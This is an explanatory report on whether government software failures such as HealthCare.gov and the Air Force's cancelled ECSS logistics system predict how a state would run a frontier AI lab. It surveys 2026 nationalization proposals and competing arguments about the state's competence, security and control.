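# Do Government IT Failures Show That a State Could Not Run a Frontier AI Lab?

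## What is being compared, and why the question has come up

Nationalization of artificial intelligence means that a state takes ownership or working control of a company that develops AI models, or builds a developer of its own. A frequent objection, above all in the United States, is based on the government's record with software. Its simplest form is that the government could not launch a website, so it could not run an AI lab. The website is usually HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance marketplace that broke down at its launch in October 2013. The objection is about research, but its evidence comes from software services, so it helps to describe both kinds of work before asking whether a record in one is any guide to the other.

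A government's delivery record is its history of building and launching software services, usually judged by cost, time and whether the services worked. A typical example is the system a US state uses to pay unemployment benefits. Someone who has lost a job applies online. The software checks the applicant's identity and past wages against other agencies' databases, applies the eligibility rules set by legislators, calculates a weekly payment and sends the money. Each claim has a correct answer, and the system has to serve everyone who qualifies, even when a recession multiplies the claims. If the system opens two years late, at three times its budget, with thousands of people still waiting for their money, it counts against the agency's record.

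A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the best level anyone has reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Researchers first use small models to test ideas about the data, the model's structure or the way it learns. These experiments may take only hours or days, and many of the ideas fail. Researchers retest the promising ones on larger models to see whether the gains hold. The lab then commits to a training run, a computation lasting weeks or months on thousands of chips, which adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step until its predictions fit the data. Further training turns the result into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Staff test what the model can do and what harm it could cause, and managers decide whether to release it and to whom. In 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public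 and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats this as a precedent for state involvement in releases. Every stage requires compute, meaning chips, data centres and power, and so does serving the finished model to users.

A state that wanted such a lab, or a part of one, could go about it in five ways:

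- It could found a new public lab, hiring the researchers, buying or renting the compute and training models from scratch.
- It could carry out a takeover, acquiring an existing lab with its staff, code and chips.
- It could set up a contractor-operated laboratory, which the state owns and pays for but a university or company runs, as with most US national laboratories.
- It could sign a defence-style contract or form a joint venture, so that a private company builds models to the government's order or shares a project with it.
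- It could take an equity stake, holding shares in a company that goes on managing itself.

"State-run lab" is a little broader than any of these and covers any research organisation that trains AI models and that a government owns, or mainly funds and directs.

Writers disagree about where nationalization begins. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government orders, the allocation of compute and national-security vetoes, and concludes that the nationalization of AI is already under way. The Cairo Review likewise treats formal seizure as the far end of a continuum. It outlines a possible American path with three stages before that point: mandatory reporting and testing, then government permission for certain training runs and releases, then classified development and priority access to chips and power.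 "Hard" nationalization would be a last resort after a crisis. This report defines nationalization more narrowly, as ownership or working control. A duty to report does not meet that definition, and neither does a small stake without votes. A lab in the third stage might meet it, depending on how much of its work the government directed.

The strength of the website argument depends heavily on the form of state involvement, because each form leaves the state a different share of the work. The owner of 5% of a company does not choose its experiments, hire its researchers or buy its chips, so a government with a terrible delivery record could hold such a stake without that record harming the lab. In a new public lab, the state would have to do everything. In a takeover, the people who know how to train models are already there, and the question is whether they would stay and whether their new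 owner would let them work. The Cairo Review warns that even in China, where the state has far more power to compel, a nationalized lab could fall behind despite privileged access to state compute if it lost its best researchers or worked mainly to satisfy bureaucratic reporting lines.

The website argument relies on a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. A city planning a tram line, for example, can ask its engineers to add up the tasks, or it can look at what earlier tram lines cost and how late they opened. The second method is often more realistic, but it needs past cases that resemble the new one in whatever causes success or failure. No state has yet taken over a frontier lab, so a forecaster has to use other kinds of cases. Benefit systems and government websites are one possible class. Others are weapons programmes, national laboratories, public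 research institutes and state-owned companies, and these classes may lead to different forecasts.

For the delivery record to *predict* anything, states with better delivery records would have to run better labs. Put as a comparison of probabilities:

P(the state runs a good lab | good delivery record) > P(the state runs a good lab | poor delivery record)

The further apart the two probabilities are, the stronger the record is as evidence. If they are about equal, the record is not evidence either way, however dismal it is. That can happen even if the conclusion of the website argument is true. Suppose that hardly any government could pay what leading researchers earn. Then states with excellent online services and states with terrible ones would both run weak labs, for a reason unrelated to websites. The claim is therefore about differences between states, or between periods in one state's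 history, and a list of failures from a single country cannot establish it alone.

"Good" also needs defining. People who make the argument usually mean a lab that keeps its models at or near the frontier at a tolerable cost. Some advocates of public ownership want other things: income for the public, a veto over dangerous products, or assured access for the armed forces. A lab that fell six months behind its rivals might fail by one of these standards and be acceptable by another.

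### Proposals and statements in 2026

Public ownership of AI companies moved from speculative writing into ordinary politics during 2026, after a dispute over military use. Anthropic had put its Claude models into classified government systems but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly objected to a supplier setting such limits. Alex Karp, the head of the data-analysis company Palantir, warned that the industry would be nationalized if it threatened white-collar jobs and snubbed the military. Elon Musk called this a "good point". Around the beginning of March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

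Altman qualified the remark by saying that he did not know, and that such a project did not seem very likely on the current course. He offered no view on how a government would staff or equip it. He was defending the principle that an elected government should outrank private companies, in a question session on X covered by Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). That is a claim about legitimacy, and it does not depend on whether the government can run IT projects well.

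The debate then turned to money. In April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, according to the Associated Press's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). In May the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued in Singapore's Business Times for nationalizing parts of the industry, and Khanna (2026) replied in *Who should own AI?* that the state would do better as a referee. In the first week of June Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, called in the New York Times for the government to take 50% of the big AI companies. Asked about public stakes that same week, President Trump said the idea "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". The Reuters columnist Mike Dolan remarked on how little separated the two men and described the episode as part of a worldwide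 wave of nationalizations since 2020, the first such surge since the 1970s.

Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. Its official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a one-time tax of 50% on the equity of every company with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies would pay in shares, and any with other businesses would have to split off those businesses within 90 days of enactment. The shares would go into a fund that Sanders values at about $7 trillion. The fund would distribute 5% of its value each year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of some 340 million residents.

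A commission of seven, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. With half the votes, it could block a resolution and would need only one more vote to pass one. The other shareholders could deadlock it only by voting together, so it would prevail in most disputes. Of the 2026 proposals, this one comes nearest to giving the state working control, but it gives the state almost no part in a lab's daily work. The summary reserves seats for labour, large-fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety, but none for anyone who has managed research or large computing systems. The state might also lose control over time. *Make AI work for ordinary people* (Munis, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic make no profit. A fund that owed the public 5% of its value every year would presumably have to sell shares to pay it, and would lose their votes. The bill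 had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and Munis thought it unlikely to become law.

The industry's own proposal is much smaller. Altman told Sanders that he supported public equity but not a 50% stake. At the start of July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was floating a 5% stake in each of the leading AI companies. Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic.

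The US government already had a model for such deals. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and by June 2026, on Dolan's figures, the stake, which had cost $10 billion, was worth $50 billion. In a TIME interview on 28 September, Trump said he would not nationalize the frontier labs. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In late November he said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use (Mint 2026, *Maybe I should do it*).

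These holdings give the government varying degrees of power. The second Trump administration had acquired equity in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Most of the money went into Intel. In U.S. Steel, the government holds a "golden share", which lets it veto some corporate decisions. A golden share in an AI developer would let a state block decisions but not run the company, and Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, mentions proposals for such shares where public safety is at stake. The TVA is the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal corporation that has generated and sold electricity since the 1930s. Advocates cite it as a precedent for a larger public role in computing capacity, power and data, and in models for national defence.

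Most calls for the government to go further and own the developers outright came from people who did not hold office. Ackerman (2026) made one on 30 October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that a technology he likens to a weapon of mass destruction should not stay in the hands of a few oligarchs. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, though the Cairo Review interprets the phrase as contingency planning. Opponents answered in equally general terms, including Adam Thierer in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 8 June.

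In the meantime, the administration set up oversight of the labs while the companies continued to run them. An executive order in the early summer created a voluntary arrangement under which labs give the government access to new models for 30 days before release, and it rejected licensing. Officials also directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, after reports that users could get around its safeguards. Officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates under an accord the companies had signed, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. Each is also to aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31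 January 2027.

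## Four readings of the same failures

Writers on public AI mostly agree that the US government has botched large software projects, but they disagree about what this implies for a state-run lab. Some expect such a lab to fail in similar ways. Others think a website is the wrong thing to compare with a lab. A third group uses the failures to identify what the government should fix. A fourth considers competence secondary, because its reasons for wanting or opposing a state project concern security, competition or free speech.

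### A warning

In June 2026 the website argument came up in reply to a proposal by Ezra Klein, a liberal columnist. Klein had suggested in the New York Times on 31 May that there should perhaps be at least one frontier-level model "under direct public control", which he called a public option for AI. The term comes from the American debate over health insurance and means a service that the government offers alongside private ones.

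Klein starts from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. It depended on the Protein Data Bank, a collection of known structures that the National Science Foundation began funding in the 1970s, and Klein thinks the advance would have been impossible without it. He sees a similar need for public investment in compute, because demand already exceeds supply and a bank like Goldman Sachs can afford quantities that public institutions cannot. He thinks the government might at least buy compute and make it affordable for universities and agencies. He also wants it to guarantee a market for AI products that solve public problems, as Operation Warp Speed did for Covid-19 vaccines, according to New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI [Ezra Klein]* (2026), a blog's summary of the column. The publicly controlled model is the most tentative item on his list, and most of the others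 need only a government that can pay for things and buy them sensibly.

Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied a week later in the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026). He pictured Klein's public option as "AI.gov", a rival to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. His argument from the delivery record has four steps:

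1. Government does well at collecting data and at running programmes under clear rules, such as sending out Social Security payments. It is not set up to produce commercial services quickly or efficiently.
2. Its software record bears this out. HealthCare.gov failed at launch after years of preparation. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, recently needed billions of dollars to update its systems, partly to move off a programming language that private companies have almost abandoned.
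3. AI is an extremely sophisticated product, and a government developer would have to compete with the rest of the world.
4. A government AI would therefore be "obsolete before it was finished".

Failing at an easy task is good evidence that someone would fail at a harder one if the harder task requires more of the same skills. A builder whose garden sheds collapse should not be hired to build a bridge. The evidence is much weaker when the tasks require different skills, since a hospital can have a hopeless appointment system and excellent surgeons. Nighohossian's conclusion depends on AI research requiring more of the same skills as building websites, but he does not argue that it does.

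His IRS example is more relevant to obsolescence than the website is. Frontier models go out of date within months, and an agency that takes decades to retire a programming language would struggle to keep that pace. But the IRS kept collecting taxes with its old code. An agency may keep old software because replacing a working system is too risky, and a lab takes no comparable risk when it replaces last year's model.

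The warning is strongest as a claim about common causes. If purchasing rules, civil-service hiring and political pressure explain why the website failed, then a federal lab would inherit the same causes, even though its work is different. Nighohossian makes this kind of argument about data centres. Legislators would fight to have them in their districts, or to keep them out. Future administrations could insist on union labour or American-made equipment, and he says politicians added such conditions to the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor factories. He expects a public data centre to cost more than a nearby private one and to take far longer to build. The government would also have to recruit engineers whose pay the best-financed companies in history have bid up. And it would have to decide which sources its model should trust, which he expects to depend on who is in power.

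Nighohossian adds that the same problems would arise if the government owned the companies, as Senator Sanders has proposed. This seems wrong for hiring and chip-buying, since a shareholder does neither. But there is better evidence than he gives that political pressure would be a problem. Adam Thierer recounts in his essay for the R Street Institute that the Trump administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. It did this without running the steelworks, and could presumably treat a data centre in the same way.

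### The wrong comparison

Glenn Lockwood worked for a contractor on US government supercomputers before he moved into the AI infrastructure business. In *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), he objected to comparing leadership in AI to the launch of "a generic web service like healthcare.gov". He thought the comparison showed a failure to understand how much AI, and the expertise it needs, differs from general IT.

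The people he was scolding favoured public AI and had used the website to argue that the government should hire more technologists. He answered that AI experts are a different and much scarcer kind of employee. If the two kinds of work have little in common, neither side can use the website to show that a state-run lab would fail or that better hiring practices would make one succeed.

Lockwood proposes looking instead at the supercomputing programmes of the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, which he calls the closest thing the United States has to a national AI infrastructure. The government pays for the machines, and contractors do much of the work. UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, for example, while companies such as IBM and HPE build the computers. These projects also run late, but Lockwood attributes the delays to the laboratories taking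 calculated risks on technology that nobody has built before, which is hard for any organisation. If he is right, delay is weaker evidence of incompetence in a supercomputer project than in a benefits website, where the technology is ordinary and the customer sets the requirements.

He is not hopeful about a government lab, even though he thinks the better comparison shows decades of success. His main reason is that he does not believe the government can hire and keep leading AI experts simply by paying them more. He also thinks that agencies move slowly because they work by consensus.

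His other doubts come from the government's record with supercomputers, which he regards as much less reliable than commercial AI clusters. He would like to see a government laboratory finish training a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), because a few training steps are enough for a paper but prove little. He also recalls that when Congress failed to pass a budget during his years in government computing, his employer kept paying him until the politicians settled the matter. He argues that a private company would never let a data centre full of expensive chips stand idle for days for such a reason.

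Lockwood also argues from the government's technical record, but his cases are closer to a lab and support Nighohossian's conclusion better than a website can. However, they rest on one man's experience, and Lockwood says he is an expert in neither AI nor policy. He also breaks his own rule at one point. In response to the claim that agencies would do better without contractors, he asks which government functions work well in-house, and brings up jury duty and the DMV, the state offices that issue driving licences. These are no more relevant to training models than HealthCare.gov is.

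Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, his co-author on a book about AI and democracy, compare a state-run lab with similar institutions and are optimistic. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, August 2026) proposes that the government take over the two companies and keep them running as public agencies, but only if they fail financially. Schneier and Sanders think this could happen because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, the best ones perform much alike, and open-source and Chinese developers give away models only a few months behind. A lab might therefore be worthless to shareholders but still employ exceptional scientists whose work many people use.

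They would split each company in two. The part that develops new models would resemble a national laboratory overseen by Congress. The part that runs the computers would resemble an electricity or water utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules on prices. They are confident because American institutions of this kind produced important innovations in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power, Congress already manages a $200 billion research portfolio, and the country has long run public supercomputing centres. They also mention public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore.

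Lockwood had answered such precedents two years earlier. He accepts that the US government has been a great innovator, but only where nobody could make money, as with the moon landing and nuclear weapons. AI is different, he wrote, because it improves products that are already profitable. His distinction helps Schneier and Sanders, whose plan is for a world where AI has stopped being profitable for the leading labs. A public lab there would face fewer rich competitors for researchers and chips. If the companies keep thriving, the plan does not apply and Lockwood's objection still holds.

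The optimists also set a different standard for success. Schneier and Sanders want a public developer to aim at usefulness, give up the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, and limit training runs according to their cost and benefit to the public. An earlier essay on Schneier on Security, *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, concedes that public funding might bring lower quality and slower innovation but argues that wider access would make up for this. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published in June, Sanders and Schneier (2026) described a public model as a baseline that private products would have to match or beat, and they did not want to seize the companies. Lockwood thinks the government could not keep up with the frontier, and Schneier and Sanders think it does not need to, so both could be right.

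### A fault to repair

The paper that annoyed Lockwood is by Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Alex Pascal, who worked in the White House for seven years. In their version of public AI, the government would own and operate some of the supply chain, which they divide into hardware, cloud infrastructure, data and models, and applications. It would also regulate private AI companies like utilities, for instance by requiring chip makers, cloud providers and model developers to be separately owned.

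In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal cite HealthCare.gov in arguing that the government should hire its own technical experts. They argue that federal agencies, after contracting out their technical work for many years, came to depend on consulting firms that charge high rates for work of uneven quality. High-profile projects such as the website failed, and the government's own abilities weakened. Experts on the public payroll, in their view, could build systems themselves and tell good bids from bad ones, so fewer contracts would go wrong. Success would then make the next project easier.

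Nighohossian takes the website to show what happens when the government builds software, but they take it to show what happens when the government pays someone else to build it and employs too few people who understand the result. On their account, a lab with a strong technical staff would belong to a different reference class from the agencies that failed. They also see the need to transform the government along the way as an advantage, calling it "a feature, not a bug" in a passage that Lockwood quotes.

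Their distrust of contracting extends to defence. Cost overruns and late deliveries are standard in defence contracts, and officials keep using the same firms even when systems do not work, because there are few other bidders and the money already spent is large. They fear that an AI programme built on defence contracts would have the same problems. They are nearly as dissatisfied with the public AI efforts that existed in 2024. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource, meant to give researchers access to compute and data, relied on companies to contribute both. They doubted that the $455 million the Department of Energy had requested for an AI initiative was enough. A contractor had developed and was operating the Pentagon's shared platform for building AI models.

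Lockwood questions whether contracting makes projects late and over budget or just happens to be present when they are. The Energy Department's laboratories rely heavily on contractors and, in his view, have done well for decades, which would be strange if contracting were the cause. One way to reconcile the two accounts is to look at how long a contractor stays. The company that runs Oak Ridge keeps a permanent scientific staff and remains responsible for the laboratory year after year, while a consulting firm hired for a website can deliver it and leave, taking the knowledge with it. On that view, what matters is whether people with the right expertise stay responsible for the work, whoever employs them. That claim is narrower than Sitaraman and Pascal's, and it leaves room for a contractor-operated laboratory, which theirs hardly does.

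Their argument about judging bids is stronger. A government that bought models from a private lab, or entered a joint venture with one, would still have to know whether it was getting what it paid for. Lockwood does not deny that in-house judgement is valuable, but he doubts that the government can get it, and accuses the two of waving a magic wand.

*America needs a national model for solving big problems with AI*, a FedScoop opinion piece from Code for America, a nonprofit that works with governments on public services, proposes a different remedy. Its main case, also from the IRS, is Direct File, a free service that let eligible taxpayers file their returns directly with the agency. Nearly 300,000 people used it in 2025, and nine in ten users of the pilot rated it excellent or above average, but the Treasury then shut it down.

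That is a small fraction of American taxpayers, and people who choose to try a new service may be easier to please than those who must use it. Even so, the same agency that Nighohossian cites for its ancient code also produced software that people liked. It failed to keep the service running through a change of political leadership, so the piece recommends continuity and the capacity to train staff and maintain a service after launch. This is also a warning for a state-run lab, but a different one from Nighohossian's. Good engineers would not have saved Direct File, and a lab would have trouble hiring good researchers if they expected the next administration to close it.

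### Reasons that do not turn on competence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, shares much of the pessimists' view of the state but still expects it to take charge of frontier AI. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he writes that he is "under no illusions about the government" and would almost never favour heavy state involvement in technology. Working at an AI lab led him to make an exception for AI.

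He argues that a government project is the best of a set of bad options. He assumes that superintelligence is only a few years away and will decide military conflicts. In his view, a startup could not protect it from the full effort of Chinese espionage. That would take severe vetting and monitoring of staff, secure premises, and physical protection of the data centres, and he thinks only a government can provide some of these. He also thinks that neither one chief executive nor a nonprofit's board should command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, whereas courts, legislatures and military tradition have at least been tested for a long time as checks on power. Companies racing one another would also find it hard to slow down when safety required it. A list of government failures cannot refute this argument by itself, because a critic would have to show that the government would do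 worse than the companies at these particular tasks.

Aschenbrenner himself describes an early government failure. After Albert Einstein's letter of 1939 warned President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible, officials set up a committee on uranium that achieved little. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding, about $135,000 in today's money. In 1941 the committee spent months ignoring a British report that a bomb could be made, and a full-scale effort began only that December. A forecast based on the American government's first two years of nuclear work would have been a bad one. But a single wartime success, and the most famous example he could have chosen, does not show how often a poor start leads to a good end.

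He expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture of cloud companies, labs and the government, and writes that the project need not be "literal nationalization". A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. In such an arrangement the state would supply money, security and command, while people who already knew how to train models, rather than officials, would run the experiments.

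He returns to competence at the end of his argument. He thinks the project is inevitable but leaves open whether it will be any good, and he says he is not confident that the government could handle the safety decisions well. The state's competence therefore affects whether people should welcome its taking charge, but not his conclusion that it will. He expected Washington to grow alarmed around 2026 or 2027 and the project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. By December 2026 officials had asked for testing and audits but had left the companies in charge of the labs.

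Lockwood also disputes the security claim directly, writing in the same year that companies training frontier models guard their facilities at least as thoroughly as the government guards classified data centres, because they fear the same foreign spies. Aschenbrenner called the labs' security abysmal. Sitaraman and Pascal side with the state, citing its decades of experience with nuclear weapons, disease samples and secrets. Lockwood replies that private companies are not allowed to compete in those fields, so there is no private record to compare with the government's good one. The website argument raises the same kind of doubt, because it also treats a record in one field as a guide to another.

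Thierer's objections to nationalization would apply even if the government had a flawless software record. He opposes outright government ownership as well as "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. His first argument is that markets discover what works because many firms try different ideas and most fail. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. He thinks that if officials chose which firms and technical approaches to support, lobbying would replace that process and the best-connected firms would win.

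He takes his evidence from regulated industries and state-owned companies. OECD reports describe political interference in state-owned enterprises and the inefficiency that results. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to head the board that regulated American airlines, concluded that the industry had captured the board so completely that the only remedy was to abolish it. These cases are arguably more like a nationalized AI company than a benefits website is, since they concern what happens to a business once politicians have a say in it. They are also stronger evidence against a state monopoly, or a protected group of favoured firms, than against a single public lab competing with private ones.

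Thierer's other main argument concerns speech. People increasingly get information through AI models, so whoever influences a model's design influences what they can read and say. A government with a stake in the leading companies would have many opportunities to pressure them. He points to the head of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage. A more competent government would make this danger worse, because it would be better at censorship. Nighohossian also worries about political influence on a public model, and that part of his case doesn't depend on the government's record with IT.

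### Where the disagreements lie

The most basic dispute is over how much a state's competence varies between its agencies. Nighohossian treats competence almost as a single trait, except in programmes that follow clear rules. Lockwood, like Schneier and Sanders, looks for it in particular institutions, so the Energy Department's laboratories count for more than the agency that commissioned a health insurance website. Sitaraman and Pascal think it depends on who works in an agency and can change when the staff change. Each view predicts a different pattern of success and failure across agencies and countries.

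If, as Nighohossian allows, governments are good at tasks with well-defined rules, it matters how much of a lab's work fits that description. Keeping thousands of chips running and serving a finished model to customers fit it better than choosing the next experiment does. Schneier and Sanders divide their nationalized companies along roughly this line, with computing on one side and innovation on the other. Thierer's argument about discovery applies mainly to innovation.

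Nearly everyone agrees that a lab depends on scarce people, but they have different people in mind. Aschenbrenner's project needs a few hundred researchers. Sitaraman and Pascal want technical experts throughout the government and expect a sense of mission to make them cheaper to hire, an expectation Lockwood finds absurd. Schneier and Sanders would match pay to civil service levels and let dissatisfied researchers leave, even though the staff is most of what they want to rescue.

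They differ about how much computing infrastructure the state has to own. Klein's minimum is to buy compute on the market, and Sitaraman and Pascal want more public data centres. *Build AI by the People, for the People*, a Schneier on Security essay older than the nationalization plan, argues that public AI is within reach because the government does not have to own chip factories or cloud data centres. The utilities proposed in August would give the government far more to run. Each step from buying to owning exposes a project to more of the delays and political conditions that Nighohossian describes, and to more of the budget lapses that Lockwood remembers.

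Many of these writers are also judging different institutions. Lockwood is pessimistic about a government that tries to duplicate the private industry from chips to applications. Schneier and Sanders would have the government take over labs that investors had already abandoned, and Aschenbrenner expects the companies to remain as contractors. Someone could agree with Lockwood about a new public lab and still think that a joint venture would work, because its researchers would stay with their employers and the government would not have to recruit them.

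## How much a poor delivery record can tell

Writers on both sides usually mention HealthCare.gov only briefly, as shorthand for government incompetence. Investigators have published detailed accounts of what went wrong there and in a larger military software project, which the Pentagon cancelled before it was of much use. These accounts help show which causes of failure a state-run lab might share. How much the failures should lower our estimate of the state's ability also depends on how often large software projects fail elsewhere, including in private companies.

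### HealthCare.gov

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required an online insurance market in every US state by January 2014, and the federal government had to run one for each state that did not build its own. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the part of the federal health department (HHS) in charge of public health insurance for older and poorer Americans, was given the job. The department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors for its case study of the project.

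CMS awarded 60 contracts to 33 companies, according to an official summary reproduced by the blog beSpacific. It placed 55 of them under existing supplier agreements. This was quicker than an open competition, but it limited bidding for the central contract to 16 pre-qualified firms. Four bid, and CMS considered only CGI Federal's proposal technically acceptable. CGI Federal built the main system, including the online application. QSSI built the system for creating accounts and verifying users' identity, and the hub that checked applicants' details against government databases.

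No company or office had the formal job of making the parts work together, a role known as systems integrator. From 2011 onwards, people inside and outside CMS suggested hiring an integrator, but the agency tried to coordinate the contractors itself, as it had when it introduced Medicare's drug coverage. QSSI did not know that every visitor would have to pass through its account system, so it provided too little capacity. Each contractor could monitor only its own system.

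The agency also kept changing its requirements. Officials did not know how many states would use the federal site or how much money Congress would provide, and they were still making policy decisions in 2013. CMS told CGI Federal to use a type of database after the company had warned that its staff lacked experience with it. Thirty of the 45 senior posts in the responsible office were vacant at some point, and seven people in turn held one director's job. Staff warned of problems, but managers were used to trouble on big projects and did not see that this project was in worse trouble.

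On 1 October 2013 about 250,000 people tried to use HealthCare.gov at once, five times as many as the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services had expected. The site began to fail within two hours, and only six people applied and chose a plan that day. The federal government had shut down that morning for lack of funding, which left the responsible offices with roughly a third of their staff for 16 days. The engineers had so few monitoring tools that they often learned from CNN that the site was down.

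Three weeks later the health department appointed a new manager, and the government's chief technology officer recruited a small team of engineers and executives from leading technology firms. They worked alongside CMS staff and the existing contractors, and tasks were assigned by skill, regardless of employer. They fixed the existing code because rewriting it would have taken too long. CMS bought monitoring tools and made QSSI the systems integrator. The site was working 42% of the time in early November and more than 90% by the end of the month. By the end of the first enrolment season, in March 2014, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan.

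The repair of HealthCare.gov was expensive and incomplete. The value of CMS's six main contracts rose from $464 million to $824 million by early 2014, although it would have risen anyway as the agency added work. CGI Federal's contract grew from $58 million to $207 million, and CMS had to pay the company for time spent fixing defects. In February 2014 the system still could not resolve about 2.6 million of 2.9 million mismatches between applications and official records.

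HealthCare.gov's recovery makes it hard to treat competence as a fixed trait of a government, or even of an agency. CMS had a broken site in October and a usable one in December, with largely the same code and contractors. In between, it gained clear leadership, better tools, a coordinator and a few outside experts. A sceptic could reply that the rescue had the White House's full attention and relied on engineers who put their lives on hold for a short emergency. A lab needs such people for years, so on this view the lesson is mostly about hiring.

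Some of the causes could easily affect a state-run lab too. Rapid turnover, unpredictable budgets and close political supervision would damage research, and CMS staff complained that senior officials spent time debating whether to write "nationwide health insurance" or just "health insurance". Other causes were specific to the project, since a lab does not have to wait for dozens of states to decide whether to use its model, and no law sets a deadline for its training runs.

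### The Air Force's logistics system

In 2004 the US Air Force conceived the Expeditionary Combat Support System (ECSS) to manage its parts, supplies and repairs worldwide. It was meant to replace hundreds of older systems and serve more than 250,000 users. ECSS was an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, software that large organisations use to run stock, purchasing and accounts from one shared database. Oracle supplied the software, and the contractor CSC was to adapt it and connect it to the Air Force's other systems.

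The cost estimate rose from $3.0 billion to $5.2 billion by October 2010, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Full use of the system, planned for 2010, had slipped to 2016 at the earliest. The Air Force cancelled the project in November 2012 after spending $1 billion for what one senior manager called "negligible" capability, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Report Details Costly, Failed Air Force Logistics Project* (2013).

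A year before the cancellation, Aronin, Bailey and colleagues investigated the root cause of the programme's problems for the Pentagon. In *Expeditionary Combat Support System* (2011), they concluded that the people who began the programme "had insufficient expertise in what they were buying". The Pentagon treated ECSS as an off-the-shelf purchase, but Oracle's software was closer to a toolkit. For every kind of part and repair, staff had to record the Air Force's procedure, such as how it stored, reordered and disposed of tyres, and then change either the procedure or the software wherever the two did not match. Aronin and colleagues added that the system was so large that possibly nobody in the world knew what it would cost.

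After the cancellation, Bliss (2013) gave the Pentagon's head of purchasing a similar explanation in *Root Cause Analysis of the Expeditionary Combat Support System Program*. The Air Force had never properly described how its logistics worked or how it wanted them to work, and it let the contractor lead in defining the requirements. The contractor was also short of expertise, and five years into the programme official documents still listed its lack of people with Oracle experience as a risk. Until about 2010 the Air Force also collected too little information to know how far behind the programme was. Officials seriously considered cancelling it in 2009 and 2010, but restructured it both times. Bliss thinks optimism and reluctance to write off the money already spent played a part.

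The two failures happened under opposite kinds of contract. CMS agreed to cover CGI Federal's costs and pay a fee on top, which gave the company little reason to control spending. The Air Force used fixed prices, which suit a buyer who can say exactly what it wants. Neither agency knew clearly enough what to ask for, so a different type of contract would probably not have saved either project. This supports Sitaraman and Pascal's argument that governments need their own technical experts.

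ECSS also shows how much results can differ within one department. Bliss notes that the Navy successfully introduced an ERP in the same period, after three pilot projects helped it work out a way of doing business that it could accept. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, evaluated eight of the department's main ERPs and looked for the best use of those that had met their objectives. The department's overall record was still poor. According to the Department of Defense (2011), GAO examined nine of its ERPs in 2010 and found that delays and overruns were common and sometimes large.

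### How often large software projects fail

A July 2014 Senate statement in the Congressional Record (2014) used ECSS to argue that the HealthCare.gov mess was "merely business as usual" in the government's purchases of large systems. Two cases, however bad, cannot establish that. Doing so would require a count that includes the projects nobody held hearings about.

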